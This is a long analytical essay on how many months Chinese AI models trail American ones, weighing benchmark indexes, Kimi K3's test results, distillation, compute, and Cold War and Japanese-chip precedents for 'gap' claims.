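If p is the chance that a model solves a task, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves the task half the time. When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI scales ability so that each extra 200 points multiplies the odds by about three.

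OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it with odds of 12.5 to one, or about 93 per cent of the time.

The same 460 points make less difference to success rates on easy tasks than on hard ones. GPT-5.5 should succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks where DeepSeek's model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time where DeepSeek's model succeeds 10 per cent of the time. CAISI's results show the same pattern. Both models scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on PortBench, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek's model 44 per cent.

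CAISI converted the score gap into months by plotting each country's best models by release date, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

Epoch's index works similarly. It also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and it can score models that have not all taken the same tests (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

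A single ability score doesn't show how a model's performance varies by subject. DeepSeek's model scored about 200 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 overall on CAISI's nine benchmarks, because it did much worse at hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench. But it beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine, all in mathematics or science, so someone who wanted help with mathematics might not have noticed any gap.

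### Eight months or two?

In its technical report, DeepSeek rated V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks for that report, while CAISI committed to a list before it saw the results. CAISI also included two sets of questions whose answers it considered unlikely to be in the models' training data.

A company can train its models, deliberately or not, on public test questions or ones very like them. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech suggests that Chinese models may do less well than American ones on tasks they have not seen before, and mentions a Chinese model whose score dropped on fresh questions. American companies are also tempted to train on test questions, so the practice would explain this difference only if Chinese companies did so more.

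Outsiders cannot check a private test, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench when it released the results. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary had used its earlier work to announce that American AI dominates. This does not show that the test was unfair, but DeepSeek could not examine the questions and dispute them.

CAISI's choice of subjects also affects the measured gap. It gives five areas equal weight, and in the DeepSeek comparison hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each. DeepSeek's model did badly on both, so the lag would probably have been shorter if those areas had counted for less. The gap that month appears somewhat smaller in Epoch's scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model released in April, scored 151.6 on the ECI, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

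CAISI's cost comparison has a different limitation, which is that it includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded American models that were clearly weaker than DeepSeek's or charged much more per token. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above. This is a reasonable way to check whether an American company sells something similar at a similar price, but it doesn't help a customer choosing between DeepSeek and one of the expensive American models that CAISI excluded. The comparison also covered only tasks that both models had solved, so it ignored money spent on failed attempts.

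### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results from 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None tested hacking or biology, and none seriously tested mathematics.

Outsiders soon covered some of the missing subjects. The figures below come from The Decoder, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) and the joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

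| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | 1,679 points | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase, office work with many files | 1,543 points | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, expert-level mathematics | About 39% | Close to 90% in some cases |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |

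K3 was therefore slightly ahead at building web pages, slightly behind at office work and far behind at the hardest mathematics and hacking. A 48-point lead on Arena's usual scale means people would prefer K3's web page to Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, and records how far it gets in exploiting them. K3 scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome.

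"The Last Ones" simulates a company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not mean that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to hack, so the results compare what the models can do. An ordinary criminal would find the American models less helpful than the table suggests, because the public versions have their safeguards on.

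Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, about the same as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half from that index, close to the "matter of weeks" that Ryan Fedasiuk had estimated, but found a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The results probably differ mainly because 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index consists of agentic tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does best. The index may be a good guide to everyday usefulness, but it is a weaker guide to how close China is to the most capable American models.

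### Looking back and looking ahead

All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag would be a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has 160 points and gains 14 a year, while the follower has 153 and gains 10. The leader had 153 points six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. But the follower needs more than eight months to reach 160. At 20 points a year, it would need about four months.

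The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, but in jumps. K3's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between the scores of two OpenAI models, released on 5 February and 5 March. K3's lag was 5.3 months counting from the first release and 4.4 months from the second. When scaling01 drew smooth lines through each country's best models, the lag was 6.1 months.

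The jumps also explain why open-weight models in Epoch's comparison lagged closed ones by only four months on average, even though their average gap of eight points should take nearly seven months to make up at 14 points a year. Epoch counts the lag from the day a closed model first passes the open model's score, and a single release can pass it by several points.

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched in April but was not made generally available, and estimated its ECI score at 161. If past trends continued, a Chinese model would reach that score around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos appeared. Moonshot's steeper trend would reach it on 23 December 2026, after about eight and a half months. These dates are uncertain, and the range for China as a whole was late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Still, the forward-looking lag was roughly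 twice the backward-looking one, because American models were improving faster.

If these trends continued, China would never catch up with the United States on the ECI but would overtake it on the Intelligence Index in late 2027. Two reasonable indexes thus give opposite forecasts, which is a good reason not to extrapolate either trend very far.

K3 does not seem to have changed the trend on the ECI. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, notes that its preliminary score was exactly what one would have expected from earlier Chinese models. The gap has also not narrowed steadily since 2023. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, puts it at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 (when DeepSeek released R1), and 9 points that November. It also cites a later comparison with Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. On this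 measure, the American lead is much smaller than in 2023 but larger than when R1 came out.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Benchmarks mostly compare the models that companies have released. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The public could not buy a model with about the same scores, Fable 5, until more than three months after that February date. The February version may not have been as good as the one Anthropic later tested. If it was, the lead inside the companies was several months longer than the lead in models customers could use.

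Legal uncertainty and safety testing can delay an American release, and scaling01 thinks more thorough testing might add about a month to the true gap. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled one release over safety concerns. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, though outsiders know little about them.

### Computing power

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but as measured by the ECI, they didn't. The paper's main argument was that matching them would matter less than people thought, because the United States had far more AI chips, and more advanced ones.

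*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. Running ten experiments at once doesn't teach researchers ten times as much as running one, particularly if experiments need to build on earlier results.

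Computing power has a more direct effect on how many copies of a model a country can run. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI for companies and the armed forces, and China would have 0.5. The United States could then run 17 times as much AI as China, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

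Parrack uses these figures to argue that the United States can slow its research for the sake of safety and still stay ahead, because its lead in chips is worth years and its lead in research only months. The argument is weaker if China evades the export controls, or if its government pools the country's chips in one project while American companies keep competing with one another. But it still shows why a lag in months is an incomplete measure of who is ahead.

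The lag is also surprisingly short. In a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Companies with fewer chips can partly compensate by using them more efficiently, and following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works.

### How much comes from American models

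Distillation is another way to save computing power. By June 2026 Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude through a total of about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP lists at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own counts, and they cover different periods.

The number of exchanges each lab allegedly collected doesn't match the quality of its models very well. Moonshot produced K3 after allegedly collecting about an eighth as many as Alibaba. That is not strong evidence against distillation, since a few well-chosen exchanges may be more useful for training than many ordinary ones, and Anthropic can only count the exchanges it detects. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores cannot separate those advances from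 the effects of copying.

According to scaling01, Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index some time between August and October 2025. Possible explanations include large-scale distillation, Chinese companies training specifically for the popular tests that make up the index, and the choice to look only at the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest.

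tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, explain why the source of Chinese progress matters. They separate what China gets from its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation or espionage. If most of it is home-grown, Chinese companies would keep advancing while American ones slowed down, and would soon catch up. If they depend heavily on American models, they would slow down too. A lag of five months is compatible with either.

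### Prices, users and armies

Axios reported that K3 cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more to run on its office tasks and took nearly an hour on each. Both can be true, because a model with a lower price per token can use far more tokens to finish a task. Comparing list prices can therefore make Chinese models look cheaper than they are for finished work.

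Many developers nevertheless choose Chinese models. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the 30 days to early October, processing about 85 trillion tokens. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models, and its figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate China's share of the market.

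A good score doesn't guarantee many users. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. CAISI found that it had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own first month.

Overall scores also leave out much of what AI companies sell. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) gives the example of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which makes one of the most capable video generators. Gul thinks no single Chinese company may ever beat the best American ones at everything, but different Chinese companies may beat them at different things.

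Military use is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China's general lag at three to 12 months in a report that a Chinese magazine translated and Huxiu republished as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The think tank judged that Chinese models were already good enough to help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but that their energy use and slow responses had prevented wide deployment. If so, a better benchmark score would give China's armed forces little they could use immediately.

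### After the November releases

In October the Chinese computer scientist Zhang Yaqin told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. Other Chinese experts in the same article were more cautious, citing weaknesses in chips, difficult reasoning and original research. By mid-November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, both stronger than the models in the earlier comparisons. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) then put the gap at up to nine months.

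The new American models lengthened the forward-looking lag, because Chinese companies now have further to go, but they did not change the backward-looking lag, which depends only on when American companies passed China's current level. The backward-looking lag does grow by a month for every month in which no Chinese company improves on China's best model. On the preliminary ECI score, K3 was at a level that American companies had passed between early February and early March, so by 5 December the lag was nine to ten months, twice what it had been in July.

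Newer Chinese models may have shortened the lag again. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and said its new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which are three or four times its size. K3 has 2.8 trillion, so if Z.ai is right, GLM-5.4 may be about as good as K3 and much cheaper to run. That would be impressive engineering, but it would do little to reduce the lag.

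Z.ai had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that the release was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If the sources are right, this is some of the best evidence that distillation had been helping, though people close to a delayed project may prefer to blame outside causes.

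The same article describes a new American rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences when data centres abroad use advanced American chips to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule could delay the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If a company releases a model five months behind the leaders and takes six months to release the next, it is 11 months behind just before that release. If it takes a year, it is 17 months behind.

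China's lag would grow less than Moonshot's if other Chinese companies released good models in the meantime. Gul sees this as the advantage of having dozens of developers, since China would remain among the leaders even if one or two failed. If four companies each released one model a year at staggered times, a new one could still come out every three months. But the rule applies to all of them, so those that rent American chips abroad could slow down at the same time. It would affect Meituan less, because Meituan already trains on Chinese chips.

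## How far the precedents fit the AI race

A lag of several months could turn out like the missile gap, which never existed, or like the American lead in memory chips in 1978, which disappeared within about four years. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) thinks that people who expect China to win if American companies slow down misjudge what Beijing can do. Siskind, by contrast, uses Sputnik to argue for action and stresses that China is an adversary that does not share American freedoms or laws.

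### The case that the alarm is inflated

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, goes furthest, writing that the story of an American–Chinese race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" ("The Most Dangerous Fiction", quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. The stronger versions of the story circulate almost entirely in the West, and people in China describe their own AI development differently.

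*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that technology companies do much of the lobbying, and compares them with earlier groups that knew more than the public and gained from exaggerating foreign threats. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author works with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports an example. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

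That is good evidence against Altman's claim, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is about what China intends, while most gap claims are about what Chinese companies can do. Japanese chip makers did not have to be racing for world dominance to take most of the DRAM market. Chinese models could catch up even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is entirely right about Beijing's aims. He has also put the point more mildly in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), which warned about the language of a race but said it also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced goals.

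*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, is about mistaken sprints, in which a country rushes to build a weapon because it wrongly thinks a rival is close. Its two examples are the missile gap and the American atomic bomb, which many scientists worked on because they feared a German one. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. According to the article, the scientists were still right to urge the project in 1942, given how little they knew, so the article is mainly an argument for better intelligence.

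The article repeats a claim from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. This is a small error, because the September estimate gave 10 to 25 launchers and four is the later count. More importantly, the article's evidence on AI is out of date. It said that the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent, and that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in America stayed there. Since then, Chinese models have come much closer to American ones. The article also cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could easily fake progress in AI and frighten its rivals into copying it. That is still a danger with military systems, but a company can't fake an open-weight model, because anyone can run it.

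Daum (2026), in *What the 1980s ‘Japan Panic’ Tells Us About Today's ‘China Threat’*, takes a passage that Jack Anderson wrote about Japan in 1988 and changes only the names. The altered passage, which describes a nation of engineers deliberately conquering a nation of lawyers and consumers, reads like current writing about China. Anderson admitted that he could not prove the conquest was deliberate and had only scraps of evidence, such as whispers and "knowing looks".

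Swapping the names shows that Americans have told much the same story about Japan and China. That similarity is a reason to distrust the parts nobody has checked, such as the rival's patience and secret coordination. But it doesn't show whether a rival is ahead, because people can reuse a true description as easily as a false one. Daum also quotes a congressional adviser who said in 1985 that the United States led in fundamental research while Japan was better at turning research into products. The adviser was largely right, at least about memory chips.

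### The case that China is different

In the 1980s, Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so its economy could become as large only if each person produced twice as much as an American. China has about four times as many people, so each would need to produce only a quarter as much. Responsible Statecraft's *Remember when Japan was going to take over the world?* argues that China may be entering a long period of slow growth, as Japan did, and that the rivalry may fade with it. That is possible, but slower economic growth need not stop a few well-funded AI companies.

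China is also a military rival, while Japan was an ally that, as Prospect points out, left its defence and much of its foreign policy to the United States. Even so, some people at the time thought a war between the United States and Japan was possible, according to Pearls and Irritations. The Mercatus Center piece, which draws lessons from the panic over Japan, calls China "a far more serious threat" than Japan ever was. The military rivalry is a good reason to worry more about underestimating China, because the mistake could do more harm, but it isn't evidence about which country has the better AI.

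Anyone worried about Taiwan might reasonably care more about gaps in munitions and drone AI than about a few points on a benchmark. Focusing on benchmarks could repeat a mistake Washington made around 1960, when it argued about Soviet ICBMs and gave far less attention to the hundreds of medium-range missiles aimed at its allies. Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues argue in *Out of Ammo* (2026) that American forces have too few weapons, and too few factories, to counter China's growing arsenal in a war over Taiwan. The war with Iran has used up many American interceptors and guided munitions. Doshi and colleagues propose buying large numbers of cheap drones and sensors within two years. One Taiwan-based analyst cited in Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) thinks China may already lead in AI for drone swarms.

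Chinese companies have overtaken foreign ones in other industries and now make most of the world's solar panels and electric cars. Daily Caller (2025) carries the broader claim that China is winning in the "new-type platforms" of the AI era. Its examples are ByteDance in social media and Shein and Temu in online shopping, and it credits subsidies, a protected home market and state support for expansion abroad. These companies show that Chinese firms are good at using AI in products, which is a different skill from building the most capable models.

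The rise of Japanese memory chips is the best precedent for people worried about China, because Japanese chip makers did overtake the Americans. But they did so partly by investing more, whereas in AI the leaders are far outspending the challengers. China could still catch up, but it would have to do so differently.

People who see threat inflation also tend to leave out cases where a rival was underestimated. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and they badly underestimated the Soviet ICBM build-up of the 1960s. Amodei and Musk expected a model like Kimi K3 to arrive months later than it did. So the record doesn't justify discounting every warning about a rival by a fixed amount.

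### Five points of comparison

The table compares the main episodes with AI. For most of these questions, AI has more in common with memory chips than with missiles.

| | Soviet bombers and missiles | Japanese memory chips | Fifth Generation computers | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could people count? | Aircraft, test flights and launch sites | Sales, prices and market shares | Budgets, processors and inferences per second | Test scores, prices, users and, roughly, chips |
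| Could outsiders check? | Hardly at all before the U-2 and satellites | Yes, though they disagreed about whom to include | Mostly, because Japan invited foreign researchers | Yes for released models, no for unreleased ones and military systems |
| Did the rival boast or hide? | Khrushchev boasted to hide weakness | Companies competed openly, but the two sides disputed hidden barriers | Japan announced very ambitious goals | Chinese companies do some of both |
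| Did the lead last? | The American lead in ICBMs ended by 1970 | Japan overtook the United States, then Korean companies caught up | Japan never took the lead | American companies have led since 2023, by 4 to 14 months |
| Did one side's progress help the other? | Little, apart from spying | Some, because knowledge spread between companies | A little, through published research | A great deal, through research, open weights and distillation |

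Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They fear that two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about the balance of power and go to war, each expecting to win. The contrast with missiles is somewhat overstated, since nobody in Washington could count Soviet missiles in 1959 either. AI is hard to measure because there are many numbers and no agreement on which ones matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks Dario Amodei, who has warned about a Chinese lead, which capabilities he means, how large the lead would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

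Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, goes further and overstates the case by claiming that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. British and American government testers published results for Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it, and anyone can run an open-weight model. During the missile gap, the US Air Force could not test-fire Soviet missiles.

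Singh is closer to the truth about unreleased models, which are as hard for outsiders to assess as missile sites were before satellites. The best-documented examples are American, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its launch. China's officials may therefore find it harder to assess their rivals than America's officials do, because American companies publish less. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who studied dozens of articles in Chinese military journals, says on a Lawfare podcast that people in China worry that they are behind and that the gap may be widening. He says they also hope that AI will eventually let them leapfrog the United States. Those articles also claim a gap, and their writers may have their own reasons to exaggerate it.

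Chinese companies don't always boast about their models. According to The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek acknowledged when it released V4 that it trailed the best American models. But Moonshot claimed to have substantially beaten GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies want customers to think well of their models, but those that use restricted American chips have good reason to keep quiet about their training methods.

### Could a short lead become permanent?

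If AI behaves like earlier technologies, a lead of a few months will soon lose its value. Another article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI has no single threshold that gives a permanent advantage and that companies soon reproduce each other's advances. The first Cipher Brief article adds that armed forces take years to adopt new AI, so a lead of months hardly matters to them.

Amadori and colleagues describe an opposing view they call the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over most AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, until no other country could catch up, and could use its lead to disarm its rivals. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself considers it plausible that a lead could become permanent at some point.

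Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's AI can do two units of useful research and the follower's one, and that both double every six months. After a year, the leader's AI can do eight units and the follower's four. The follower is still six months behind, but the difference has grown from one unit to four. If power depends on that difference, a constant lag becomes more dangerous over time.

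No earlier episode is a good test of whether a lead in AI could become permanent. Memory chips come closest, because companies that had made more chips could make the next ones more cheaply. Korean companies still overtook the Japanese leaders. But those companies learned by making chips, whereas AI systems might design their own successors, so the comparison can't rule out a permanent lead in AI.

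But a rival can catch up faster by drawing on the leader's work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Soviet scientists could not have built their bomb so quickly without stealing secrets from the American project. Rivals can now also learn from products on public sale. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that they do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems if they can copy the public models on which those systems depend. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes distillation as a way for Chinese developers to make gains at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible.

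Distillation does not let a follower fully catch up with the leader, as a guest points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The guest adds, however, that a constant lag of six to nine months is little comfort once models become dangerously capable. CNAS's *Red Lines* likewise argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, and finds that they can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks.

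This is a stronger argument for concern than most claims about who is ahead, and it does not depend on the size of the gap. But it is a poor argument for racing, because if American progress helps Chinese companies, faster American progress will also make Chinese models dangerous sooner.

### What is known of China's aims

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign that the Chinese state was investing heavily in a Manhattan Project for AGI. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and the country's leaders had not made AGI a national goal. They wanted AI mainly to make the economy more productive. The two writers concluded that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the possibility of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

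More recent evidence from Transformer supports this. China's AI+ plan, its most detailed national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says Communist Party leaders have long asked what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals in the next five years.

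Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, sees a more aggressive aim. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in a match that Chinese censors had told websites not to show live. Herman writes that the government then mobilised the nation to dominate AI. Its national AI plan, published less than two months after the match, does aim for world leadership by 2030. But a government can want the leading AI industry without expecting superintelligence or wanting to use it to subdue other countries.

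Amadori and colleagues list some signs of stronger Chinese interest in building superintelligence. China's government has announced a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics. It has reportedly warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, and the head of Alibaba has called AGI his company's primary objective. These signs are inconclusive. The investment fits a plan to automate factories as well as one to build superintelligence, and the travel warnings show only that officials think these people know valuable secrets. Alibaba's goals may also differ from the government's.

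Plans and speeches can mislead, so it helps to look for the traces a large project would leave, as Roland Inlow of the CIA did with Soviet missiles. A state project to build superintelligence would need a very large share of China's advanced chips. Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power. The absence of such a move is probably the best evidence that China is not sprinting for AGI, though if Beijing had decided to do so last month, there would be little sign of it yet.

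Americans who think the first country to build AGI will rule the world may also assume that Chinese leaders agree, which would repeat the mirror-imaging that Garthoff found in American estimates of Soviet forces. But a rival can change its mind. Khrushchev built very few of his first ICBMs, and a decade later the Soviet Union had more ICBM launchers than the United States. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing. Trump and Xi were also due to continue talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Liu and Widder, so policy documents from 2025 may already be a poor guide to what Xi thinks.

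### Can a false gap start a real race?

A false claim of a gap could make itself true. If American leaders wrongly believed that China was racing, they might spend more, relax safety rules and restrict exports. Chinese leaders might then conclude that they must race too, and Americans might take that response as proof that they were right. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces a Cambridge collection of essays that challenge the idea of a race. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that treating AI as a contest with one winner makes a war more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

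The history partly supports this argument. The American build-up after the missile gap gave Soviet leaders a reason to catch up, but they had already begun some of their own construction, and their arms industry itself later helped keep production going.

The evidence in AI is also mixed. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is direct evidence of the mechanism, but from only one person. American export controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to train models on domestic chips, as Meituan has done.

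China published its national AI plan in July 2017, before the story of an AI race had spread in Washington, so that story can't explain why China began. AlphaGo is a better explanation. China's leaders also respond to what the United States does, and they would probably resent export controls however American officials justified them. Washington has not raced consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

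Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also think that no race to AGI has started, despite the rhetoric. They and Rendall fear that a race would leave less time for safety work and could end with people losing control of AI altogether. If they are right, a false alarm could do much more harm than in the 1960s, when the main harm was that the United States bought missiles it did not need. By their argument, a race would be just as dangerous if the gap were real.

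### Do false alarms pay off?

Some people defend false alarms because they can bring benefits, such as the National Defense Education Act and ARPA after Sputnik, or the speech recognition research funded partly out of fear of Japanese computers. Even the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article concedes that not every rush to compete based on a mistaken fear is harmful.

The alarm over Sputnik probably did help to pass the education act, though many of the benefits credited to the act also had other causes. Counting only the useful spending that followed is also misleading. The Gaither panel, responding to much the same fears, wanted many times as much money for weapons and shelters as the act provided for education. The alarm looks like a bargain today partly because Eisenhower rejected much of that request. Kennedy and McNamara resisted spending on missiles less firmly. The 1986 chip agreement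 probably cost American buyers far more than American chip makers gained.

The fear of Japan had another benefit that had little to do with government spending. Prospect notes that American critics of Japan in the late 1980s also admired it and thought the United States would have to copy its methods. American chip makers copied Japanese quality control, which helped them stop losing ground. Some American companies are similarly learning from China by building products on its open-weight models, while some officials want to ban those models.

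So far, the alarm over China has expanded export controls more than public research. The government has funded far less research than the 2021 commission wanted, but it has restricted chip exports more than the commission proposed. Alarm about AI may therefore not lead to another education act like the one passed after Sputnik.

### How people reason from precedents

Historians and political scientists have found that officials often use analogies badly. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May discuss the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at an army base in New Jersey, American officials remembered the pandemic of 1918 and had more than 40 million people vaccinated against a new pandemic that never came. Neustadt and May recommend listing what is known, unclear and presumed about the present before looking for a precedent, and then listing the precedent's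 similarities to the present and its differences.

American companies have had the highest-scoring model on Epoch's index since 2023, but it is unclear how much Chinese progress depends on American chips and models. Many people on both sides assume that a lead of a few months would give a country lasting power. The missile gap is a useful warning about such assumptions, but it can't replace evidence about AI.

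Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War* (1992), studied how Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided to send troops to Vietnam in 1965. The advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong found that these comparisons shaped what the advisers thought was at stake and which options they expected to work, and were not just used to justify decisions already made. He also found that people tend to choose precedents for their surface similarity and to keep them when the evidence no longer fits. Sputnik and a chatbot that also surprised Americans have this kind of surface similarity.

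Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is more positive. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, whose authors tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race. Critics of the analogy object that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when its subjects differ, because it can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed and make people consider bolder ones. Her defence works for finding policy ideas, but is less help in judging whether China is about to overtake the United States.

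Choosing only famous cases makes forecasting from precedents even less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that politicians have made 20 gap claims and half were true. If people remember eight of the ten false claims and two of the ten true ones, 80 per cent of the claims they remember will be false. The missile gap became famous because it turned out not to exist. Hardly anyone remembers that in 1960 the same intelligence agencies correctly forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 250 medium-range launchers. People who want to raise the alarm choose cases just as selectively, such as Pearl Harbor and the Soviet bomb of 1949.

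A fairer test would check every forecast from a given period, as Albert Wohlstetter did when he disproved the belief that American officials always exaggerated Soviet forces.
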